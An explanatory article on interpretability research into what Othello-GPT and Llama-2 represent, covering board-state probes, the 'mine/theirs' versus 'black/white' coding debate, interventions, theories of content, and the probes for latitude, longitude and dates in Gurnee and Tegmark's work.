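# What Othello-GPT and language models represent: disputes over board-state, place and time probes

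## Probes, interventions and the question of content

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that learned to continue written records of Othello, a board game. Llama-2 is a family of much larger networks that learned to continue text. Neither received a picture of a board or a map of the world as input. Researchers have nevertheless found internal states that track the board in Othello-GPT and geographic location in Llama-2. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers of mind disagree about what those states represent.

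Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) showed in *Emergent World Representations* that a small classifier can recover the state of each square from the numbers Othello-GPT computes while processing a list of moves. When they altered those numbers until the classifier's output matched a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on that board.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran place names through Llama-2 models and used linear probes to recover each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. The same method recovered dates, such as the year a historical figure died.

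Each finding can be interpreted in several ways. The state that lets a classifier recover "black disc on E6" might represent a black disc, a disc belonging to the player about to move, or which squares are still unplayed. It might also be an intermediate step in working out the legal next moves. A quantity inside Llama-2 that rises with latitude might represent latitude or summarise which words tend to appear near a place's name.

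### Tokens, moves and activations

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a trained model might put most of the probability on "be". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers on its internal connections, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

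Othello-GPT works in the same way with a vocabulary of sixty tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. A game is a "sentence" such as E3, D3, C4. The vocabulary has no tokens for colours or the board, and nobody gave the network the rules.

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares. Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the flanked discs then flip to the player's colour. Discs are never removed from the board. A player passes only when they have no legal move, and the game ends when neither player can move.

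Some facts about the board are much easier than others to get from a list of moves. Discs are never removed, so a square is occupied if and only if it is one of the four centre squares or already appears in the list. Colour is harder because a disc can flip many times, and its current colour depends on the moves played around it and their order. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the input tokens, while the full board state, including colours, is in general a non-linear one.

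The network computes in layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer updates that vector with information from the tokens before it. An activation is the vector at a given layer and position while the network processes a given input. Activations are 512 numbers long in Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, and from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers long in the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and much of the research consists of looking for directions in this space along which something recognisable varies.

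### Reading and changing activations

Researchers usually look for representations in a network with a probe, a small classifier or regression model trained to predict a chosen variable from activations. They run the network on many inputs, save the activations for each, label them with the variable's true value, and fit the probe on part of this data. If the probe predicts the variable well on the rest, the variable is decodable.

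A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the activation. For one square of the Othello board it has the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $W$ holds one row of weights for each of the three states (black, white, empty), and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a continuous variable such as latitude the probe is a regression, $\hat{Y} = A\hat{W}$, with one activation in each row of $A$. Gurnee and Tegmark choose the weights that minimise

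$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of its training sample. They score the result by R², the share of the variable's variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean $\bar{y}$ scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

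A non-linear probe inserts a further stage, $p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets it detect variables that a single weighted sum would miss. But a program can compute the Othello board from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe could in principle do the same from activations that only preserve the moves. Its success would then reflect its own computation rather than the network's. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes more generally that a probe's score depends on the probe, the data used to train it and the network under study.

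A linear probe may accurately decode information that plays no part in the network's output. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that correlations are easy to find, and Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the success of their own probes does not show that the model uses the decoded variables.

Interventions are meant to close this gap. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations in the middle of a run, made to see how the output changes. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on E6. Li and colleagues keep the probe's weights fixed and move the activation instead, in small steps:

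$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the same board with a black disc on E6, $L$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Once the probe classifies E6 as black, the model continues its computation from the altered activation, and the experimenters compare its predicted moves with the legal moves on $B'$. With a linear probe, they can simply add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activation.

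### Vehicles, contents and the frog

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, though the word "representation" tends to blur the two. The vehicle is the internal state, or the direction in activation space, that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines what would make the representation correct or mistaken. On a paper map, the lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. Machine-learning writing often blurs the distinction by using "feature" for both. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from two influential papers on neural networks in which "feature" sometimes means something in the input, such as a dog's snout, and sometimes a neuron or a direction in the network. The word "representation" is also used in two senses. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The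 Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that engineers apply it to any useful internal encoding, while philosophers usually require a state to do more than track something in the world to count as representing it.

A probe can find an internal state that may represent something, but it cannot establish what that state represents, because the experimenter chooses the labels. Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, so their probes could only classify squares in those terms.

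The standard illustration of what is missing is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are usually flies. When one passes, a state in the frog's visual system becomes active and triggers the snap. That state could represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food. All three descriptions are true on nearly every occasion in the pond, so a researcher who recorded from the frog there for a year would find that the state correlated about equally well with each. If someone flicks a pellet past the frog, it snaps at that too. The state was correct and the frog unlucky if the content is "small dark moving thing", but the state was mistaken if the content is "fly", even though the cause and the snap are the same on both readings.

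If the state represented whatever causes it, it could never be mistaken. Millière and Buckner explain that if a bee sometimes triggers the state, the content would be "fly or bee", so the state would be right about the bee too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren conclude from it that correlation alone cannot determine what a state represents.

The rival descriptions are candidate contents. When they are true in the same cases across all the data tested, they are coextensive, and decoding on those data cannot separate them, though better data sometimes can. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, compares Othello-GPT with the frogs and toads discussed in this literature, and notes that biologists made progress on the toad by testing more inventive hypotheses with more specific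 experiments. He expects work on networks to narrow the options in the same way. That seems right for some candidates. A black disc belongs to the player about to move on black's turn and to the opponent on white's, so probing on both players' turns can distinguish the label "black" from the label "belongs to the player about to move". It is less obvious that a cleverer experiment will help when the rules of the game closely link two candidates, as they link the state of the board to the list of legal moves.

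### What theories of content require

Naturalistic theories of content try to explain representation without presupposing a mind that interprets. Millière and Buckner list two main conditions that these theories share: the state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Most theories add that the state must have a function, something it is supposed to respond to or bring about, because a state that can fail at its function can be wrong. Teleosemantic theories, which rely most on this idea, say that a state's function is what evolution or learning selected it to do. The frog's state meets the conditions on information and use under every candidate description of what it represents, so the dispute over the frog is largely about the state's function.

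Jacqueline Harding turned conditions of this kind into tests for neural networks. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations, meaning the activations a network produces across all the inputs of a task, represents a property Z:

- **Information.** The pattern of activations bears information about Z.
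- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent Z for some input.

The test for information is a successful probe, and the test for use is an intervention that removes the information about Z, leaves information about other properties roughly as it was, and makes the output worse "in an expected way". The change must be an expected one because almost any large disturbance makes a network perform worse. In an example Harding takes from a referee, a model puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are" after "the man with the children". If an edit removes the information about singular and plural, the two verbs should end up near 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence that the model had been using grammatical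 number.

The test for misrepresentation starts instead with a case in which the network fails. The experimenter changes the activation so that probes decode the true value of Z, then checks whether the output improves. In Othello-GPT, this would mean finding an illegal prediction where the probe also decodes a disc's colour incorrectly, correcting that colour in the activation, and checking whether the network then predicts a legal move.

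Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. They are relative to a task that the investigator stipulates, which lets her set aside whether networks trained on text can represent the world beyond it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to her first two but drops misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so a list meant to diagnose representation can do without the misrepresentation condition. That may be right if the question is whether a state represents anything at all, but it is less convincing when the question is what the state represents, because candidate contents differ in when the state would be misrepresenting.

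Harding's use test requires changing one property while holding others fixed, which is impossible if two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can separate them. In that case, she allows that it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

### The contested inference

Most arguments about the two cases concern some part of the following chain:

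1. A variable X is decodable from the network's activations.
2. Changing the activations along the decoded direction changes the output as a change in X would.
3. So the network represents X.
4. So the network has a world model.

Steps 1 and 2 are experimental claims, open to the usual checks. Steps 3 and 4 are interpretations, and both are in dispute.

Kenneth Li, the Othello paper's first author, illustrates this chain of reasoning with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow sits outside a window, hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and after many visits starts to call out legal moves of its own. On the windowsill, the friends find two kinds of birdseed in a grid that matches the current board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Li concludes that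 the crow has formed a model of the game. The parable is persuasive, but it assumes that the crow sorts discs by colour rather than by whose turn it is, which the experiment leaves open. The two kinds of seed match the two colours of disc, so a reader has no reason to consider the alternative. Othello-GPT contains only activations, and the probe supplied the division into black and white.

The move to 3 is therefore open to two separate doubts. The state may not represent anything, and may only be a link in the causal chain from input to output. Or it may represent something other than X. The second doubt is especially pressing for language models. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that a match between internal states and some structure in the world may be a by-product of their matching a different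 structure, which happens to resemble the first and explains the system's behaviour more directly. For a model trained on text, patterns in the text are the obvious candidate for that other structure.

Claim 4 depends on the term "world model", which has no settled meaning. Some writers require only that internal states mirror the relations in a domain and affect behaviour, while others require something the system can run forward to plan or to work out what would have happened. Li's essay takes low probe error alone to suggest that "there exists a world model" in the network, which moves from 1 to 4 before any intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark are more guarded. They write that their models possess "basic ingredients of a world model" but deny that maps and timelines amount to a dynamic causal one. One can consistently accept 3 and reject 4, since a network could represent the state of every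 square without having anything that deserves to be called a model of the game.

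## Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues trained probes on activations from every layer of Othello-GPT to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, while the best non-linear probe misclassified 1.7%. On a network with random, untrained weights, the non-linear probe's error never fell below 25.4%, which suggests that the probe relied on information the network had learned in training and did not just reconstruct the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

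This mattered beyond Othello because many researchers who study the internals of neural networks work from the hypothesis that these networks represent features as directions in activation space, so a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover a feature. A network that clearly tracked a board in some other way would have counted against this hypothesis.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same trained network and changed the labels. Li and colleagues had used absolute coding, in which a disc is black or white. Nanda and colleagues used relative coding, in which a disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent. They tested the probes on 1,000 games that they had kept out of the probes' training data. Their table gives the percentage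 of squares that each probe classified correctly, by layer:

| Layer | Linear, random network | Linear, black/white/empty | Non-linear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
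| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With absolute labels, the linear probe peaks at 75.0% accuracy and the non-linear one at 98.7%. With relative labels, a linear probe of the same form reaches 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found almost the same gap between linear probes, which reached at best 75.8% with absolute labels and 99.5% with relative ones.

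Othello fills one square per move, so about 47% of squares are empty when averaged over a game, and a probe that always answered "empty" would score higher than the figures in the table's random-network column. Li and colleagues' linear probe scored 71 to 73% on a random network. Against that baseline, training improved the linear reading of black and white by only a few points. The comparison between the two sets of labels still holds, because both linear columns for the trained network come from the same activations.

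The first row is also doubtful. In the paper's notation, layer 0 is the point before any layer has run, where the activation contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. As expected, the absolute probes there barely beat the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues get by ignoring the game and choosing each square's most common state at that move number. The relative probe's 90.9% is far too high for so little information. Hazineh and colleagues report 90.8% after one full layer, and their later figures rise in step with the relative column, so that column probably starts one layer later than the absolute ones. Even with the column shifted, the linear relative probe beats the non-linear absolute probe at every layer for which both have a figure.

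### Why the linear probe missed the colours

Take one occupied square and suppose that the network computes two numbers. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is the product of the two:

| Disc | About to move | $m$ | $t$ | $m \times t$ | Colour |
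|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Theirs | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| Theirs | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

A linear rule computes a score $am + bt + c$ and answers "black" if the score is positive and "white" if it is negative. To get both black cases right, the rule needs

$$a + b + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + c > 0$$

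Adding these gives $c > 0$. To get both white cases right, it needs

$$-a + b + c < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad a - b + c < 0$$

Adding these gives $c < 0$. No choice of weights can satisfy all four conditions. (A linear rule can get three of the four cases right. That 75% has no connection with the 75.0% in the table of probes, which is a three-way accuracy over all squares, including empty ones.)

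A linear probe trained only on black's turns could tell black from white, because $t$ is always +1 there and the colour equals $m$. A probe trained only on white's turns would also succeed, with the opposite weights. If the training data include both and the four cases are equally common, these opposite weights cancel, and the probe minimises its training loss by giving $m$ and $t$ no weight and assigning even odds to black and white.

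A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, and two hidden units are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - t)$$

This equals 2 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. So the non-linear absolute probe probably scored high because the network represents $m$ and $t$ linearly and the probe does a small calculation on them. Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board, but part of the non-linearity they attributed to the network came from their probe.

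The same account roughly predicts the linear absolute probe's accuracy. The probe can easily detect whether a square is occupied. If it identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random, it would score about 47% plus half of the remaining 53%, or 73.5%. The observed peaks of 75.0% and 75.8% are barely higher, though Li and colleagues' figure of 79.6% leaves a little more to explain.

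Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a further reason not to be impressed by a score in this region. Garg fitted classifiers to summaries of the move list that recorded which player had placed each disc but never simulated a flip. They got 80% of squares right, while the linear absolute probe got 74%. Garg treats such a result as a floor and scores a probe by how far it gets from the floor to the best possible accuracy:

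$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is 1 because the moves completely determine the board. The linear absolute probe scores −0.30, so on its own it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear relative probe scores 0.92, measured from a floor of 81%. With Garg's decoders, a non-linear absolute probe gets only 45% of the way from the floor to the ceiling, much less than the accuracies in the earlier papers would imply. One might expect roughly this result if the non-linear score partly measures how well a particular probe has learned to multiply.

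### What the activation carries and what one direction carries

The network may represent "black" and "white" as well as "mine" and "theirs", since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two codings without loss. Colour is $m \times t$, and since $t^2 = 1$, multiplying the colour by $t$ gives back $m$. Similarly, if you know which way a person is facing, "the door is on her left" and "the door is to the west" tell you the same thing. Harding's information criterion requires a successful probe, and both codings would meet it as long as the probe is allowed to be non-linear.

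Processing the list of moves cannot add information about the board, so the network's deeper layers contain no more of it than the list does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which Garg uses to set the ceiling for probe scores. Training can only change the form in which that information is available.

The transcript records squares and never colours, so if white moved first and every disc had the opposite colour, the list of moves would be the same. Hazineh and colleagues summarise the rules with white moving first, and Li and colleagues with black, but nothing in the input to either network would reveal the difference. For Othello-GPT, the absolute label "black" can only mean "belongs to whoever moved first". Both candidate contents therefore relate a disc to a player, either the one who moved first or the one who moves next.

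The tie between the codings holds for the whole activation, which includes $t$, but not for a single direction. A direction that carries $m$ is enough to tell whether a disc is mine, but black and white remain equally likely until one also knows $t$. If the vehicle is the direction that the linear probe finds, decoding across both players' turns favours "mine" over "black".

A defender of "black" can reply that the vehicle is instead the product of the activation's coordinates along two directions, one for $m$ and one for $t$. This product tracks colour perfectly, and the definition of information does not rule it out. The disagreement is then about why a direction should count as a vehicle when a product of two coordinates does not.

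### Is ease of reading evidence of content?

The usual answer is that attention heads and neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the network's activations. All of them can therefore use a variable immediately if it lies along a direction, while computing a product takes an extra stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest something like this as a possible reason why linear representations emerge at all, but they leave a full explanation to future work.

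This is a good reason to expect a network to lay out the variables it uses along directions, but it does not show that the network uses every variable that lies along one. Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller networks, and the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes recovered the relative board with about 91% accuracy from both a one-layer network and the first layer of the eight-layer one. Yet when they altered the decoded board in one-layer networks, the predictions did not change to match. Nor did they when the board was altered at the last two layers of the eight-layer network, where the probes were close to their best.

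Linear readability is not necessary for use either. The non-linear stage inside a layer could compute colour as $m \times t$, much as the probe does, and later layers could then use it. But the network doesn't need colour to predict legal moves, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. If one swaps the colours of all the discs and also swaps whose turn it is, the legal squares stay the same. Hazineh and colleagues call relative coding the more natural choice for this reason, since finding the legal moves requires knowing which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's, but not their colours. This argument supports relative coding better than the probe scores do, because it concerns what a correct prediction depends on.

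Nanda and colleagues are themselves wary of relying too much on linearity. They imagine a network that has a perfect model of the physical world and computes the gravitational force between two objects, which varies as $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between them. A researcher finds a neuron in this network whose value is $d^2$. The researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

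The Othello example shows that whether a representation is linear depends on the choice of variables. Relabelling can turn a non-linear representation of a quantity into a linear representation of some function of it. In Othello, changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs" changed the verdict from "non-linear" to "linear", although the activations stayed the same.

It is a less reliable guide to content. Distances are never negative, so $d$ and $d^2$ determine each other, and whenever the neuron is wrong about one it is wrong about the other. "Mine" and "black" don't determine each other, because a disc that stays black changes from mine to theirs when the turn passes. A state that represents one will therefore be mistaken in different circumstances from a state that represents the other.

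"The eye of the beholder" also seems too strong even for the physics case. The example appeals to Newton's law to make the square look natural, and that is an appeal to the computation, not the observer. If later parts of the network divide by the neuron's value and never take its square root, the network uses the square, whichever quantity a researcher finds convenient to plot. It may remain undecided whether the neuron represents the distance or its square, but the choice matters little when each determines the other.

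### Heads that follow one player

Attention heads provide a different kind of evidence. An attention head draws information from earlier positions in the sequence, and its weights show how much it takes from each. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each of these heads switches between even- and odd-numbered moves from one position to the next. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same pattern in their network, where such heads make up nearly all of the third and fourth layers. The heads appear even in a one-layer network.

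If a network built a black-and-white board in the most direct way, some of its heads would always collect black's moves, whoever was about to play. The alternation between colours fits relative coding better. It also has an advantage over probe accuracy as evidence, because researchers can see it in the attention weights without training a probe on labelled squares.

However, the heads gather information about who placed each disc, and later flips can change who owns it. As a rough measure of the difference, Garg's floor for the relative labels, which uses only who placed each disc and ignores flips, is 81%, compared with 99% for the full relative board. The heads therefore supply only one ingredient of the relative board. A network could also gather "my" moves in this way, work out the flips, and multiply by $t$ at the end to obtain colours. The linear probes are evidence against that last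 step, at least in any form that leaves colour along a direction, so the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than alone.

### Whose discs are "mine"?

Even if relative coding is right, the word "mine" suggests more than the experiments establish. Hazineh and colleagues describe the network as acting alternately as the white player and the black player. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) calls the perspective "egocentric", though it labels the discs "current" and "opponent".

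If the content were first-personal, the state would represent a disc as belonging to the system whose state it is, as when a player thinks "that one is mine". There is little reason to think Othello-GPT's states have such content. It predicts the moves of both sides in games where both sides move at random, and it has no side of its own. A disc that has not been flipped is "mine" at one position and "theirs" at the next. A network that chose moves for only one player might be a better candidate. But if that player were always black, "mine" and "black" would be true of the same discs in every game, so decoding could not show which of the two the network represented.

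Interpreting the representation as "same colour as the next player to move" assumes less than interpreting it as "mine", because it relates each disc to whoever is about to play and doesn't require a self. It also fits the labels "current" and "opponent" better.

On an even more minimal reading, the network could distinguish the players by odd and even positions in the move list, without tracking whose turn it is under the rules. In an ordinary game, black makes the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones. "Mine" would then mean "belongs to the side that moves at odd positions if the next position is odd, or at even positions if it is even". As long as the players alternate strictly, these are the same discs as those with the "same colour as the next player to move".

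After a pass, a direction that tracks the next player and one fixed by odd and even positions would give opposite labels to every disc on the board. Suppose black moves, white cannot, and black moves again. The vocabulary has no token for a pass, so the transcript lists black's two moves one after the other. From then until another pass, black's moves fall on the positions that used to be white's. The direction that tracks the next player would have to change with the actual turn, while the one fixed by position would keep alternating as before.

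Li and colleagues generated the 20 million training games by sampling from the tree of possible Othello games, and *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes them as uniformly random legal play. Neither description includes a count of passes, but if the generator followed the full rules, it would be surprising if none of the games contained one.

Nanda and colleagues label black discs "mine" at every odd timestep and white discs "mine" at every even one, and mention no exception. Lee and colleagues use the same scheme and explain that black moves at odd timesteps, but that stops being true once a player passes.

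So the 99.6% directly measures agreement with labels based on odd and even positions. How much it counts against the next-player reading depends on how many positions come after a pass has put the numbering out of step with the turn, and that count is missing. Suppose one position in fifty is like this. If the decoded direction tracked the next player, it would mismatch the labels on nearly every disc at those positions. Most of them would come late, when the board is almost full, so accuracy would drop by around 1.7 percentage points, which is too much for a probe that scores 99.6%. If such positions are ten times rarer, the score cannot distinguish the two readings.

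Even with a count, a high score would not show that the network lacks a direction for the next player, because training fits the probe to whichever direction matches its labels. A better experiment, which needs no new network, would take games with passes, label the positions after each pass in both ways, and compare the probes.

Even if the network predicts legal moves after a pass, it could still be using a code based on odd and even positions. It would only need an extra rule to predict a legal move for "theirs" when "mine" has none.

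Cao and colleagues come closest to this case. They sort illegal moves into three classes: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without flanking anything, and playing out of turn, which means making a move that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes on activations after the fifth layer can distinguish legal moves and the three illegal classes from one another. In a transcript, a legal move after a pass looks like a move out of turn, since in both cases the player who moves is not the one strict alternation predicts. They differ only in whether the other player had a legal move. A probe that reliably told these two apart would be good evidence that the network registers passes, but the reported scores pool all legal moves, so the scores don't show whether the probes can do this.

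### Chess

Chess removes part of the ambiguity. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each probe sorted a square into one of thirteen classes: empty, or one of the six types of piece in either colour. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on a sixteen-layer network and 99.1% on an eight-layer one, against about 75% on networks with random weights. The use of human games matters because, as Karvonen reports, linear methods had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human play. Karvonen attributes this to the small dataset of about 130,000 games.

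The chess networks read the game record one character at a time, and moves vary in length, so the turn does not alternate between odd and even token positions. Something else must mark the turn in these networks. It could be the move number that the record prints before each of white's moves, so the networks need not understand whose turn it is in any rich sense.

Chess has no passes, so it cannot separate "the next player" from "the player whose move comes next in a strictly alternating list". Karvonen's design also provides limited evidence about relative coding. Following Nanda and colleagues' finding, Karvonen trained one set of probes on white's moves and another on black's. Within each set the turn is constant, so "white" and "mine" either always coincide or are always opposite, and a linear probe would do equally well whichever coding the network used. Likewise, in the product example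 from Othello, a probe trained only on black's turns succeeds with either coding.

Comparing the weights across the two sets would be more informative. The code is relative if the direction for a white pawn on white's moves resembles the direction for a black pawn on black's moves, and absolute if it resembles the direction for a white pawn on black's moves. Chess would be a good test because white and black pawns advance in opposite directions, so a network cannot compute the legal pawn moves from "mine" and "theirs" unless it also uses the turn.

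### Separating the square from its owner

A linear probe for Othello consists of 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. The probe doesn't require the directions for "mine on E6" and "mine on C3" to be related. The network could represent the two independently, or they could share a component that means "mine" on any square.

Lee and colleagues built a probe that assumes the second arrangement. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of the labels "current", "opponent" and "empty". A linear map turns the activation into a matrix $B$, which records which label goes with which square, and the probe scores each combination as

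$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

The scheme is a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way to encode structured objects in neural networks. It multiplies a vector for each role by a vector for whatever fills that role. Here the squares are the roles and the labels are the fillers.

The factored probe matches the linear probe's 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. It needs only two dimensions for the labels. The main one separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the components back together, they recovered directions very close to those of separately trained linear probes. This match is notable because the factored probe uses only 52 to 56 dimensions for the squares, so it has to rely on regularities among the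 linear probe's directions. With the full 64, it could store those directions in another form. Compressing the linear probe to about the same number of parameters, without separating square from label, gave only 85% accuracy.

The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board. About 60% of the learned vectors nearest to each square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The row and column distance between two squares explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. Lee and colleagues trained a control probe on the same boards, with random codes in place of the network's activations. For that probe the figure was 24%, so the probe's design and the statistics of Othello positions account for only part of the pattern.

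These results make it more plausible that the network has something like a common component for "belongs to the player about to move". They cannot show that the component has that content rather than the odd-and-even one, because the labels come from the same numbering scheme. Lee and colleagues also decline to claim that Othello-GPT stores the board in this factored form. They had to choose squares and owners in advance as the parts to look for, much as Li and colleagues had to choose black and white.

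## Coordinates and dates, or word associations

In Othello, probing on both players' turns can separate "black" from "mine". Place names don't allow such an easy test, because Lyon's location doesn't change and texts about Lyon share much of their vocabulary with texts about other French cities. A language model's internal state that tracks Lyon's location will usually also track which words occur around its name.

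### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark trained no language model. They took the Llama-2 models and a family of smaller open models called Pythia as their developers had released them, and fitted only the probes. They compiled six lists of names, each with a location or a date attached, and ran every name through the models, in the basic version with no other text around it. At each layer they saved the activation at the name's last token, because a name such as "Canary Islands" takes up several tokens and the network has not seen all of them until the last. They then fitted their ridge-regression probe to part of each list. The last three columns give R² on the remaining names for the three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), at a layer 60% of the way through each network:

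| List | Names | Predicted variable | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
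| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Non-linear probes never improved R² by more than 0.02 over linear ones, so the information the probes recover is encoded linearly.

The world places come from a database built on Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those whose English article had at least 5,000 views in three years, so these are places that people write about. About a quarter of the names came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the activation at the word "Iowa". But "Iowa" is still in the input, and it indicates roughly where the county is.

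They also varied the text before the name. Asking for the place's latitude and longitude made little or no difference to the probe's accuracy, but adding ten random tokens lowered it noticeably. For headlines, probing at a full stop after the last word worked better than probing at the word itself. The model seems to compute the coordinates or date whenever it processes a name, whether or not the text asks for them.

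Gurnee and Tegmark ask whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations "that reflect the real world", and report evidence for the latter. Others have since adopted this reading. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used only the vectors that commercial models return for a text. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, ranked the remaining texts along it, and took the recovered order as further evidence that such models capture time. As a control, they defined the axis with randomly chosen texts. This guards against chance alignments in a high-dimensional space, but it doesn't separate time from vocabulary, because texts from the same years share both.

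### Country labels and unseen countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the most direct alternative themselves. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, active only when a place belongs to that country. A probe could then compute latitude as

$$\widehat{\text{lat}}(x) = \sum_{c} \text{lat}_c \cdot [x \text{ is in } c]$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the latitude of the country's centre, about 43 for Italy and about 0 for Kenya. Every place would land at the centre of its country and the score would be high. But the model would represent only which country a place is in, and the layout of the countries would come from the labels used to train the probe.

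"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tests the country-label hypothesis by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe trained without Italian places has no learned weight for "in Italy", so if the hypothesis is right, it should do no better than chance on Italy. The paper measures this with proximity error. For Lyon, this is the share of places whose predicted position is closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. Chance is 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it did not. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, while leaving out a borough of New York City raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, close to chance.

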